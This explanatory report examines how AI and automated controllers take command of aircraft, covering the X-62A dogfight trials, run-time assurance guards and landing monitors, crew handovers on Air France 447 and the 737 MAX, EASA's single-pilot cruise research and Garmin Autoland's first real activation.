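The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to imitate other aircraft. The school and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) used it to test learned controllers, which they call agents, in the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that the programme went from simulated dogfights to a real aircraft in under three years. Edwards AFB's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* records 12 test flights between 1 and 16 December 2022, including some for a separate Air Force programme. The agents fought simulated opponents at close range and beyond visual range.

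The school's commandant, quoted by DefenseScoop (2024), called this the first time machine-learning agents had controlled a fighter's flight path. An earlier adaptive network on the F-15 had only modified how the aircraft responded to a pilot's commands.

The aircraft's guard was much older than the agents. The Air Current reports that engineers first proved its "safety trips", which monitor over 200 limits, in the late 1990s and left them unchanged when the aircraft received new computers for AI in 2022. Two safety pilots could also disengage the agent. With these protections, engineers could swap agents in minutes, or revise one after a flight and fly it again within hours. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, counts more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights, or nearly 5,000 per flight.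 That pace would be hard to imagine if each version needed its own full certification.

In September 2023 the agents flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. They began with defensive manoeuvres and progressed to nose-to-nose engagements, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second apart. A safety pilot could hardly have noticed and corrected a mistake in that time, so the automatic limits and the rules of the exercise must have provided much of the protection.

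The safety pilots never had to take over, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). Officials would not say how often the agents won, and the programme's manager said the purpose was to show that such agents could be tested safely. The flights are good evidence of that, but much weaker evidence of the agents' reliability. Even if the same agent had flown all 21 flights, the absence of takeovers would support only a claim that they are needed in fewer than about one flight in seven.

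The programme also depended on pilots aboard who could fly the aircraft themselves. An operator who removed them would need an automatic backup that could fly the aircraft home.

### Later flights on the X-62A and the Gripen E

Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the X-62A on 3 May 2024 while AI agents responded to a simulated threat. FlightGlobal reports that neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls. That September, engineers tested a guard based on control barrier functions. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that the guard passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately pushed against the limits. The test was demanding, but the primary controller was human. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) had put a similar guard around a neural network, but only in a simulation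 of the X-62A.

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by a test pilot, criticised the X-62A's tests for lacking real sensors, uncooperative opponents and missions other than air combat. The HAVE HEAT campaign addressed part of this criticism with an agent that made 27 intercepts over eight flights using live data from an infrared sensor, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed*. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) describes agents that evade missiles, again with test pilots able to disengage them.

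In 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab let Centaur, an AI agent from the German company Helsing, fly a Gripen E with a pilot aboard. The Gripen E is a production fighter, whereas the X-62A is a specialised test aircraft with its own safety system. Centaur's task was combat beyond visual range, which allows more time for decisions than a close dogfight. Saab reported only three flights. These are too few to show how reliable Centaur is, but they suggest that such software can run on an aircraft that air forces already buy.

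### Monitors that check for unfamiliar inputs

A guard that checks height, speed and acceleration may not detect that a camera system has misidentified a road as a runway. If the guard gets its position from the same camera, it will have the same error. An AI that relies on images therefore also needs a monitor that detects when its interpretation of them is unreliable.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) draws on EASA's guidance to distinguish three kinds of monitor. An input monitor tests whether the image belongs to the operational design domain. An output monitor tests whether the network's answer is uncertain or inconsistent. The third kind would look inside the network to see whether it has detected the features it normally uses to find a runway. The network can give a confident answer to an ordinary-looking image without detecting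 those features, and the paper proposes discarding the answer when that happens.

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that checks a neural network's output. The network finds the four corners of a runway in an image and estimates the uncertainty of each corner's position. A conventional program calculates the aircraft's position from these corners, then projects the runway's known corners back into the image from that position. If the projected corners differ from the network's by much more than the estimated uncertainty, the monitor rejects the result.

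The researchers trained the networks on 10,093 images and tested them on another 1,261. The average error was between 0.5 and 0.8 pixels, depending on the network, compared with 1.5 to 10.6 pixels for a more standard design. The network was slightly overconfident, and the researchers suggest increasing its uncertainty estimates by about 20 per cent. In one case, it placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. When they introduced the same error into all the test images, the monitor's scores were clearly separate from its normal scores.

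That result is encouraging, but it covers only one large error that the researchers already knew about. They did not report how often the monitor would raise a false alarm or miss a naturally occurring error. The system processes 30 to 60 images a second, so a false alarm on even one image in a thousand would mean an alarm about every 17 to 33 seconds. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but let more errors through.

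Some errors would pass at any threshold. The program uses the eight coordinates of the four corners to calculate six numbers, three for the aircraft's position and three for its orientation, which leaves only two independent checks. If the network placed all four corners slightly too far left, the result would look almost exactly like a correct image from an aircraft pointing slightly to the right. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor cannot detect errors that are perfectly correlated in this way.

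Even a reliable monitor would weaken the case for putting an AI in command, which is that the AI might handle unfamiliar conditions better than ordinary automation. The monitor takes control away from the AI when it detects something unfamiliar. This is sensible for a landing system, because the aircraft can climb away and try again, but it removes the AI's potential benefit along with the risk.

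### When damage makes the backup's model wrong

Run-time assurance is a strong reason to tolerate an unproven controller when designers have identified the danger and can predict how the aircraft will respond. Structural damage makes that prediction less reliable. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are invalid if the real system differs significantly from the model.

The next table is for the same diving aircraft, again descending at 100 m/s with a delay of one second, but now damage limits how hard it can pull up. The guard still acts at a height chosen for the undamaged aircraft.

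| Hardest possible pull-up | Height needed | Result if the guard acts at 250 m | Result if the guard acts at 380 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 g (undamaged) | 230 m | Recovers with 20 m to spare | Recovers with 150 m to spare |
| 4 g | 270 m | Hits the ground at 34 m/s | Recovers with 110 m to spare |
| 3 g | 355 m | Hits the ground at 64 m/s | Recovers with 25 m to spare |
| 2 g | 610 m | Hits the ground at 84 m/s | Hits the ground at 67 m/s |

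A generous margin therefore covers moderate damage, but not all damage. On United 232 the control surfaces did not respond at all, so no height would have been enough for a normal pull-up. Damage can also make the backup dangerous, since a 5 g pull-up could break a weakened wing.

One reply is to include uncertainty in the model. Engineers specify a range of disturbances and errors, and the guard acts while the backup would still succeed in the worst case. This works, but it makes the guard intervene earlier. A guard that allowed for a 2 g limit would act at 610 metres, which on a healthy aircraft is 3.8 seconds before the last possible moment. The designers of Auto GCAS allowed 1.5 seconds. Early interventions would not annoy an AI, so its guard could be more cautious than a pilot's. But a more cautious guard would also interrupt more manoeuvres that the AI was performing correctly, perhaps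 including unusual ones needed in an emergency.

Another option is to update the model during the flight. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this is easier when the guard simulates each recovery in flight, since engineers need only change the simulation's parameters. If the model included the fact that the damaged aircraft could pull only 2 g, the guard could act at the right height. But the guard would have to estimate that limit from the aircraft's behaviour, possibly within a few seconds, and the quickest way to find it is to pull hard. The guard would also become an adaptive system, with many of the verification problems it was meant to avoid.

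A guard can also work without a proven backup. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design in which any controller, including a neural network, can propose a recovery. The guard checks each proposal during the flight and keeps the last one that passed, so it always has a recovery ready. In the paper's simulations, groups of F-16s flown by neural networks avoided collisions even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. This design could allow a much wider choice of recoveries than a single roll and pull-up, which might help a damaged aircraft. But the check still uses a model of the aircraft, and damage could make the stored recovery impossible to fly.

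Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, reduce the proof needed by checking only the conditions the system could reach in the near future. With 100 grid points for each of six variables, checking every combination would cover a trillion points, while checking along a single path might need about 100. Their method warns of a violation before it happens, provided the predicted region contains the system's future behaviour. The method does not make this easier to guarantee after severe damage.

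Defenders can fairly reply that a guard doesn't have to work in every emergency to be worthwhile. Auto GCAS has saved lives even though it doesn't protect against every kind of damage. In the earlier inequality, a good guard lowers h, the rate at which the AI causes disasters on otherwise uneventful flights. But it does much less to establish a, the chance that the AI loses the aircraft in an unforeseen emergency. Hobbs and colleagues say that run-time assurance should add to confidence in the primary controller, not replace it.

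Hobbs and colleagues suggest guards at several levels, from stabilising the aircraft to planning the mission, but the idea is harder to apply at the mission level. A guard can check that a route avoids high ground, but it is much harder to write a rule for when a captain should give up on reaching an airport. Circling at a safe height, the usual backup for an aeroplane, works only while there is fuel and thrust. After the bird strike, US Airways 1549 could not stay airborne for more than a few minutes whatever its crew did, so a guard would have had no safe condition to return it to. Hobbs and colleagues mention research on minimising the damage when a collision is inevitable, but such a guard would have to choose between bad outcomes, as the captain did when he chose to land on the river.

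## Air France 447 and the 737 MAX: handing control between machine and crew

When neither an AI controller nor its guard can cope, the last backup is usually the crew. The X-62A's safety pilots were well suited to that role because they were test pilots on short flights, watching for trouble, but they never had to take over. Airline crews have had to take over from conventional automation without warning. In 2018 and 2019, two crews also faced automation that repeatedly overrode them.

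### Air France 447: from autopilot to stall in under a minute

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 with 228 people aboard was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had gone to rest and left two copilots at the controls. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigator BEA, concludes that ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air. The measured speeds stopped agreeing, and the autopilot and automatic thrust control disconnected.

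The flight control computers also changed mode. In their normal mode, they stop a pilot from raising the nose so far that the wings stall, or lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. Without consistent airspeed readings, the computers dropped this protection at almost the same moment that the crew gained manual control.

| Seconds after the autopilot disconnected | Aircraft | Crew |
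|---|---|---|
| 0 | An alarm sounds, and the aircraft starts rolling right | The pilot in the right seat takes control, makes large roll corrections and pulls the nose up |
| 5 | The stall warning sounds briefly | The pilot in the left seat asks what it is |
| 11 | The nose is rising towards 11 degrees | The left-seat pilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 13 to 20 | Messages appear in quick succession | He reads them out in no clear order |
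| 31 | The left display shows a correct speed again, about 50 knots lower than before | He has noticed the climb and is asking his colleague to descend |
| 46 | The stall warning starts again and continues for 54 seconds | The right-seat pilot applies full thrust and raises the nose |
| About 60 | All three speed displays agree, at 185 knots | He keeps raising the nose |
| 97 | The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute | The captain returns |
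| 263 | The aircraft hits the sea, killing everyone aboard | |

The copilots took over an aircraft in good condition. Its engines worked, and its control surfaces followed their commands throughout. Even in the degraded mode, the computers kept it nearly level when nobody touched the stick, so the right-seat pilot had little to do in pitch. He could not have left the controls alone for long, because the thrust was slightly too low to hold the speed. But the BEA found that such events do not endanger a flight as long as its speed, pitch and thrust stay unchanged. Instead, the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute and lost speed until it stalled.

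The computers had changed mode because a check for blocked Pitot probes had detected a sudden drop in several measured speeds. The displays listed the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, but not the cause, which the crew needed to know. One early message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which could have suggested that the main danger was flying too fast. The BEA thinks the right-seat pilot may have feared this, which would explain why he reduced thrust at one point and kept the nose up. An altitude alert also sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds and may have masked other warnings.

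The stall warning became misleading. The stall was so severe that the measured speeds fell below 60 knots, which switched the warning off. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the measurements became valid and the warning came back. At least twice he responded by raising the nose again, and the warning stopped. The flight director, a pair of bars that shows the pilot where to point the nose, had also disappeared and returned in a different mode. Just before the long stall warning, its bars were indicating a climb of 1,400 feet per minute.

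Other crews had behaved much like the pilots of Air France 447. The BEA studied earlier losses of airspeed readings in cruise and found that no crew had carried out the emergency manoeuvre for them. Almost all the crews that heard a stall warning considered it irrelevant. Those flights had stayed close to their intended paths, so the handover had usually worked, but not because crews followed the written procedure. The manufacturer, the airline and the authorities had nevertheless concluded that the procedure kept the risk under control.

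The captain's return shows how little an extra pilot can do when he arrives late. His colleagues began calling him about 45 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and he reached the cockpit about 50 seconds later. By then the aircraft was stalled, with an angle of attack above 40 degrees, and he never identified the stall. He had not seen how the aircraft got there, the speed displays had become invalid again, and the copilots could only tell him that they had lost control and had tried everything.

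Air France 447 is evidence against designing automation to disconnect at the first inconsistency and rely on the crew to take over. It is a weak argument for an AI that can improvise, because the loss of airspeed readings had a known cause and a written procedure. Conventional software could probably have held a safe pitch and thrust for the minute or so that the failure lasted.

### The 737 MAX: automation that kept taking control

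The two 737 MAX accidents involved the opposite problem. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions these tended to push the nose further up when it was already high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS operated when the pilots flew manually with the flaps retracted. If a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS turned the stabilizer, the horizontal part of the tail, to push the nose down. The pilots could stop or reverse this with switches on their control wheels, but if the sensor reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

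MCAS used one sensor at a time. On Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one for the whole flight. MCAS first moved the stabilizer for 10 seconds, and the crew reversed it. They later extended the flaps, which kept MCAS inactive for almost two minutes, and then retracted them. Over the next six minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The crew countered each input, but near the end they did not fully reverse it. All 189 people aboard died.

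A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault on its previous flight. After several activations, they noticed that the stabilizer was moving by itself, and the captain used two cutout switches to disconnect its motor. He switched the motor back on, but the problem returned almost immediately, so he disconnected the motor again. The crew adjusted the stabilizer manually for the rest of the flight and landed safely. Whether a crew survived the failure depended on how quickly they recognised it.

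On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 also used the cutout switches. Their left sensor read 59 degrees higher than the right. But the switches disconnect both the automatic control of the stabilizer and the pilots' electric control. The crew used them while the stabilizer was still pushing the nose down, so they had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder shows two brief electric adjustments by the pilots, which suggests that they had switched the motor back on. Five seconds later MCAS activated again, and the aircraft dived. All 157 people aboard died.

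A switch that disconnects automation is useful only if the crew can then fly the aircraft. Designers of an AI in command would have to consider what condition the aircraft might be in when a pilot presses the switch, and which controls the pilot would lose along with the AI.

### Four seconds, and what Boeing left out of the simulator

Boeing's safety assessment relied on the pilots to stop an unintended activation. Boeing assumed that they would readily recognise the movement, take "immediate action" to relieve the force on the controls, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabilizer. These assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance. In 2020, the US House transportation committee reported that the assumed response time in federal guidance was four seconds, and that one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator and had found the result catastrophic.

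Boeing tested the assumption with pilots in a simulator, but reproduced only the movement of the stabilizer. On both accident flights, the faulty sensor also made one pilot's control column shake to warn of a stall, and triggered alerts that speed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. The accident crews had to identify the stabilizer problem amid these other warnings, which the simulator pilots did not experience.

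The NTSB found that the crews responded differently on each of the three flights, and that their responses did not match Boeing's assumptions. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes the NTSB's chairman describing a gap between the assumptions used in certification and what the crews experienced. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reports that the NTSB recommended better methods of checking such assumptions and wanted similar reassessments for most other airliners. The NTSB based its findings on preliminary accident reports, but Boeing's tests had omitted the alerts regardless of what those investigations would conclude.

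The assumption about pilots also determined how safe the software had to be. Because Boeing expected pilots to respond in time, it classified an unintended activation only as "major". If Boeing had assumed that some crews would fail to respond, it could hardly have justified letting one faulty sensor activate the software, since no single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophic condition.

MCAS was conventional software, with no learned component. It behaved as designed on the accident flights, pushing the nose down when the sensor reading was high and doing so again after five seconds. Traceability and formal verification both compare software with a specification, and here the specification was wrong. Traceability would not have revealed a fault, because the code implemented the requirements. Formal verification could have proved that MCAS responded to every high reading, but that response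 was the problem.

This weakens the claim that verified software is safe and unverified software is not, but verification is still useful. Once investigators understood the accidents, engineers could identify the requirements responsible and change them. The revised MCAS compares both sensors and activates only once for each event. If a neural network had learned to push the nose down in response to a faulty sensor, retraining might have corrected that case, but nobody could have been sure what else had changed. Verification would have been even more useful if it had covered a property of the whole aircraft, such as "no single faulty sensor can repeatedly push the nose down", though somebody would first have had to think of that property.

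### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why a crew is likely to be a poor backup. She observed that designers automate because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the tasks that designers don't know how to automate, which tend to be the hardest. Someone who takes over in an emergency needs more skill than usual but has had less practice, because the machine does the routine work.

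Watching a machine does not replace practice in operating it. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. If the computer also makes decisions faster than a person, or from more information, the person cannot check them properly and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. She recommended simulator training but pointed out that unknown faults cannot be simulated. The most reliable systems may need the most training, because their operators get the least experience of intervening.

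The right-seat pilot of Air France 447 had flown 368 hours in the previous six months, with 18 take-offs and 16 landings. If he had flown manually for five minutes during each, which is only a guess, he would have had less than three hours of practice, or under 1 per cent of his flying. None of it would have been at cruising altitude, where the air is thin and large movements of the stick are dangerous. According to the BEA, neither copilot had ever trained in flight to fly the aircraft manually at high altitude.

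Experiments suggest that relying on automation erodes pilots' thinking skills more than their manual ones. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues reported on 16 airline pilots who flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft was mostly intact, even when they rarely practised it. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on did worse at these tasks.

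In 2017, Annemarie Landman and colleagues compared how 20 airline pilots recovered from a stall in a moving simulator when they expected it and when they did not. The pilots found it harder to follow the recovery procedure when the stall surprised them, although they knew the procedure. Both samples are small, and neither experiment reproduced a real threat to life. But the results agree with what the BEA said about training. Pilots practised stalls at low altitude, in exercises where they knew what was coming, so they never experienced the surprise or had to work out what was wrong.

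More practice would help crews with known failures. To take over from an AI that had just failed in an unforeseen situation, they would immediately need a general understanding of how the aircraft flies.

### A time budget for taking over

A handover succeeds only if the crew finish it while they can still recover the aircraft. If T is the time between the start of the problem and the last moment for recovery, then

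detection + alert + understanding + action < T.

Air France 447 gives a rough value for T. About 55 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the long stall warning had been sounding for nine seconds, and the BEA considered that lowering the nose would still have brought the aircraft back within its limits. Detecting the problem and alerting the crew had taken about a second. The crew spent the rest of the time trying to understand the situation and never did.

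When an AI controller leaves its operational design domain, monitors that check for unfamiliar inputs may detect this, but they miss some cases, and then the crew must notice the problem themselves. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) cites a 1971 study of how long pilots take to notice that a colleague is failing. One pilot simulated a subtle incapacitation, and the other took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to detect it, with an average of 90 seconds. The following table uses that average, along with invented times for understanding and action.

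| Stage | The controller detects the problem | The crew have to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1 s | 90 s |
| Alert | 1 s | None |
| Understanding | 20 s | 20 s |
| Action | 8 s | 8 s |
| Total | 30 s | 118 s |
| Compared with 55 s available | 25 s to spare | 63 s too late |

In the second case, the crew would be too late even if they understood and acted instantly. An AI's errors might show up on the instruments sooner than a colleague's confusion, but they might also take longer to notice, particularly if the AI kept correcting for a growing problem. NASA's adaptive F-15 could follow the pilot's commands well while it was close to instability, so a pilot watching its path would have had no reason to worry. When such a controller reached its limits, the crew would take over the aircraft in its worst condition, with most of the available time, T, already gone.

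MCAS had a simple form of this weakness. A faulty sensor put it outside the conditions its designers had assumed, and the software did not detect this. It could easily have done so by comparing that sensor with the aircraft's second one, which disagreed by 20 degrees in one accident and 59 in the other. An AI in an unforeseen situation may have no such comparison to make, because its sensors can all be working correctly while its training has prepared it poorly for what they measure.

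Designers could lower the alarm threshold to give the crew more time, but this would produce more false alarms. Suppose a monitor raised one false alarm per 1,000 flight hours, and the crew needed to take over from the AI once per million hours. Over a 24,000-hour career, a pilot would get about 24 false alarms and have roughly a 2 per cent chance of ever getting a real one. The pilot might reasonably assume that the next alarm was false too. Before Air France 447, crews had already learned to treat stall warnings in cruise as false.

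The alarm should also indicate what is wrong. The Air France crew could tell from "Autopilot disconnected" that they had to fly the aircraft, but not what had caused the disconnection. An AI that could report only that its inputs were unfamiliar would leave its crew in much the same position, although a display of the aircraft's current pitch, thrust and safe limits would give them somewhere to start.

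### What EASA's research on single-pilot cruise found

Aircraft manufacturers have asked European regulators to let one pilot fly an airliner alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. EASA commissioned the Dutch and German aerospace centres to study whether this could be as safe as the present arrangement. The lone pilot would mostly be supervising automation, and if something went wrong, the second pilot would have to step in without having followed the flight.

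Rutten and colleagues combined earlier research, interviews, a pilot survey and experiments in A320 and A350 simulators. The planned solo periods lasted up to 150 minutes. In the fatigue experiment, pilots flying alone reported boredom, and 80 per cent of the crews reported high fatigue. Several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. The pilots' workload was comfortable or lower, so the difficulty was staying alert with too little to do, as Bainbridge had predicted.

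The sleeping pilot is not available quickly. People think less clearly just after waking, which is called sleep inertia, and earlier research suggests allowing up to 35 minutes for recovery. Only 55 seconds were available on Air France 447. The simulator experiment found that sleep inertia had no effect on how crews performed after the second pilot returned early, and crews handled an engine fire equally well with and without an interrupted rest. But few pilots took part, and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started. In another experiment, most pilots found it hard to obey a rule that kept them out of the work until they had recovered, especially when they were the captain.

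Loss of cabin pressure leaves even less time. At 35,000 feet, a person can act for only about 15 to 30 seconds after a rapid loss of pressure. In that time the sleeping pilot would have to wake, recognise the danger and put on an oxygen mask, and Rutten and colleagues could not say whether this was feasible. They assumed that the aircraft would begin an emergency descent automatically, in which case the machine would protect both pilots until one of them could take over.

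Pilots reported difficulty working as a team again when one returned to the cockpit from an interrupted rest, partly because that pilot had been out of touch with the flight for so long. A pilot working alone also had no colleague to check their decisions. During a simulated medical emergency, one solo pilot chose an unsuitable diversion airport, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot came back. Software could check some predictable tasks, but the researchers had found no replacement for a colleague who questions a decision.

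They concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate safety equal to that of two pilots. EASA adopted a similar conclusion, but took current cockpits as the reference. According to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-pilot Operations Research* (2025), the agency wants more research and new technology before it goes further.

The researchers could not assess the systems the manufacturers planned to use, such as those for detecting an incapacitated pilot, because the manufacturers had not given them the details. Their result therefore does not show that solo cruise is more dangerous. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, goes further and doubts that the risks could ever be made tolerable. It argues that automation can make two pilots safer but cannot make up for a missing one. Its members' jobs depend on the answer, and the manufacturers' sales may too, but the lack of a second pilot to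 check the first is a real gap.

If the lone pilot becomes incapacitated, Rutten and colleagues require the automatic flight system to keep the aircraft safe until the resting pilot takes over. This requirement also creates a problem for any plan to have the crew rescue an AI. If the AI serving as the crew's backup relied on that same crew as its backup, the safety case would be circular, because each would depend on the other during the minutes when neither may be able to cope.

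The crew and an AI might divide responsibility according to how much time a decision allows. The crew of Qantas 32 spent about 50 minutes working through their options, and a pilot who had been resting could have helped with much of that. People could therefore keep authority over diversions and other slow decisions, even if an AI proposed them. They may not be able to take over in time to stabilise the aircraft, because a crew that has not been flying may need longer to understand the problem than the aircraft can remain under control. The division also works less well after damage, when only the AI may have learned how the aircraft still responds. For the fastest decisions, a safety case should give little or no credit for a human takeover, and the AI would have to be safe enough without it.

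## Garmin Autoland: automation that takes command when the pilot cannot fly

Many small aircraft fly with one pilot, and if that pilot collapses there may be nobody aboard who can take over. Garmin, an American avionics maker, built its Emergency Autoland system for this situation. The system picks an airport, flies there, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines. The FAA first certified it in 2020. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority counted more than 800 equipped aircraft in mid-2024. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports that the total had passed 2,500 by October 2026, with only one recorded use in a real emergency.

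Autoland is probably the closest thing in civil aviation to a machine in command. It handles all three layers of the command loop, from keeping the wings level to deciding where to land.

### From the button to the runway

A pilot or passenger can start Autoland by pressing a button. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* also describes two ways in which it starts by itself. If the software detects erratic flying, it steadies the aircraft and checks whether the pilot responds. If the cabin loses pressure, a related function called Emergency Descent Mode first takes the aircraft down and then makes the same check. In both cases, Autoland takes over if the pilot does not respond. AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)* reports that Emergency Descent Mode descends to 15,000 feet. Franklin (2021), in *Emergency Autoland*, an article for EASA, adds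 that the software monitors whether the pilot has been inactive.

The autopilot and automatic throttle then hold the aircraft level, or climb it away from high ground, while the software looks for an airport. It considers airports within 200 nautical miles that have a published GPS approach. According to Twin & Turbine, the software weights many criteria, including fuel, runway length, terrain and current weather, and ranks the airports within 0.8 seconds. It prefers airports with a control tower. If the rain or snow at the chosen airport later exceeds a limit, it picks another.

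A synthetic voice announces a Mayday on the radio. After 25 seconds, which gives controllers time to move other traffic, it announces the airport, the runway and the minutes left until landing. Controllers can talk to the passengers, but the software cannot follow their instructions. Phil Straub, who heads Garmin's aviation division, told Digital Trends that the present infrastructure is "designed around an air traffic controller verbally speaking to a pilot". Autoland avoids this problem because everyone else gives way to a single aircraft in an emergency, an arrangement that could not work for routine traffic.

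To cancel Autoland, the pilot presses the button that disconnects the autopilot.

Nothing in Garmin's public descriptions suggests that Autoland has a learned component. Its engineers broke a pilot's choice of airport into separate criteria, and test pilots reviewed the weights and the resulting choices. Pilots' judgment therefore entered the software as numbers that people chose and could inspect. The Air Current's reporter, not Garmin, calls the algorithm explainable and the system deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same result. Straub mentioned speech recognition, which often uses machine learning, among the technologies Garmin had developed earlier. But Autoland does not act on what controllers say, so speech recognition could hardly affect where it flies.

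### Judging it against an unconscious pilot

Airliners have landed themselves in fog for decades. Category III systems, which do this in the lowest visibility, need two or three copies of the autopilot, radar altimeter and navigation equipment, plus suitable equipment at the airport. Straub told The Air Current that holding Autoland to the one-in-a-billion standard would have put it out of reach for much of Garmin's market.

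Garmin argued for a lower standard by comparing Autoland with what happens when no one can fly the aircraft. In 1999 a Learjet lost cabin pressure over the United States, flew on for nearly four hours with its pilots unresponsive, and crashed in South Dakota, killing all six people aboard. Straub describes a flight that has lost its crew as "post-catastrophic". If such flights are almost certain to crash, even a system that failed one time in ten would save most of the people aboard. The FAA and EASA generally accepted the argument, though they still required extensive flight tests and an analysis of how the system could fail.

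Far less evidence is needed. About 30 landings without a failure are enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a system fails less than one time in ten. By the spring of 2019 Garmin had made 800 test flights and more than 800 landings in the Piper M600 alone. If the final version of the software made 300 of those landings without a failure, that would show, with the same confidence, that it fails less than one time in 100.

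These tests are also unusually realistic. The aircraft is healthy in this emergency, so a test pilot can reproduce it almost exactly by leaving the controls alone. Garmin could therefore measure how often Autoland would lose the aircraft in one, which is usually the hardest part of the trade-off to estimate.

The assumption that the aircraft would otherwise crash is a little too strong. AIN's *NTSB: Passenger Safely Lands King Air C90A after Pilot's Cardiac Arrest* (2026) describes one flight that landed safely without such a system. Such cases would have to be very common to defeat Garmin's argument, though, and a pilot flying alone has no passenger to help.

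A more serious problem is that outsiders cannot check what the regulators accepted. Straub would not tell The Air Current which requirements the regulators had relaxed or what development assurance level the Autoland software met, and the FAA gave no details either. These details matter because requiring fewer duplicate autopilots is a different concession from requiring less carefully developed software.

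### Situations outside the design

Most of the entries below come from the FAA and Franklin. The Air Current reported that Autoland cannot abandon a landing and climb away (go around). The entry on engine failure comes from *Garmin’s Autoland*, an AVweb commentary written shortly before certification.

| Situation | What Autoland does |
|---|---|
| The GPS signal fails | Flies straight on and does not try to land until the signal returns |
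| The runway is closed or shortened | Does not check the official notices, so it may choose that runway anyway |
| Vehicles, people or other aircraft are in the way | Cannot detect them and relies on its radio messages to clear a path |
| The runway is slippery | Receives no reports of braking conditions |
| The landing starts to go wrong | Cannot go around |
| No suitable airport is in range | Keeps flying, climbing if necessary, while it searches |
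| The engine fails or the fuel runs out | Stays above stalling speed as it descends, and probably lands off the airport |
| The pilot has slumped onto the controls | May not be able to move them |
| The aircraft has a mechanical fault | May not work |

When the pilot is unconscious, these risks are mostly acceptable. A small chance of landing on a closed runway is better than flying on until the tanks are empty. But Autoland takes command without being able to improvise. It is designed for an aircraft in good condition whose pilot cannot fly, and it would have been no help on United 232 or US Airways 1549.

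### Colorado, 20 December 2025

The first real emergency did not match the design assumption either. A Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop, had left Aspen with two pilots and no passengers. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said the cabin rapidly lost pressure as the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet. Both pilots immediately put on oxygen masks. Emergency Descent Mode and Autoland engaged automatically, and Autoland landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver.

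Neither pilot was incapacitated. The radio announced "pilot incapacitation" because that is the standard message. In a statement quoted in Thurber's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation*, Buffalo River's chief executive said the crew chose to leave the system engaged. They were in cloud and ice over mountains and did not know why the pressure had failed. He also blamed the "binary (all-or-nothing) function" of Garmin's emergency systems, and said the pilots were ready to take over if anything malfunctioned.

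The reason Autoland engaged is less clear. According to the FAA's general description, it should engage after an emergency descent only if the pilots do not respond to a check. The operator's statement leaves open whether this crew missed the check, were too busy to answer it, or chose not to.

The FAA first said that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control. But another pilot told Thurber that he had heard someone on the emergency frequency, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, report a loss of cabin pressure. A recording described by The Air Current suggests that the accounts differ because the crew could transmit only on the emergency frequency while Autoland was engaged, and changing it would have meant cancelling the whole system. The tower controller treated the King Air as an aircraft without a radio, cleared it to land on any runway, and held other traffic.

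The FAA said it was investigating, and the NTSB said it was gathering information to decide whether to investigate. Neither appears to have published findings since. The FAA later told The Air Current that it might update training and procedures, and Straub said Garmin was learning from the event.

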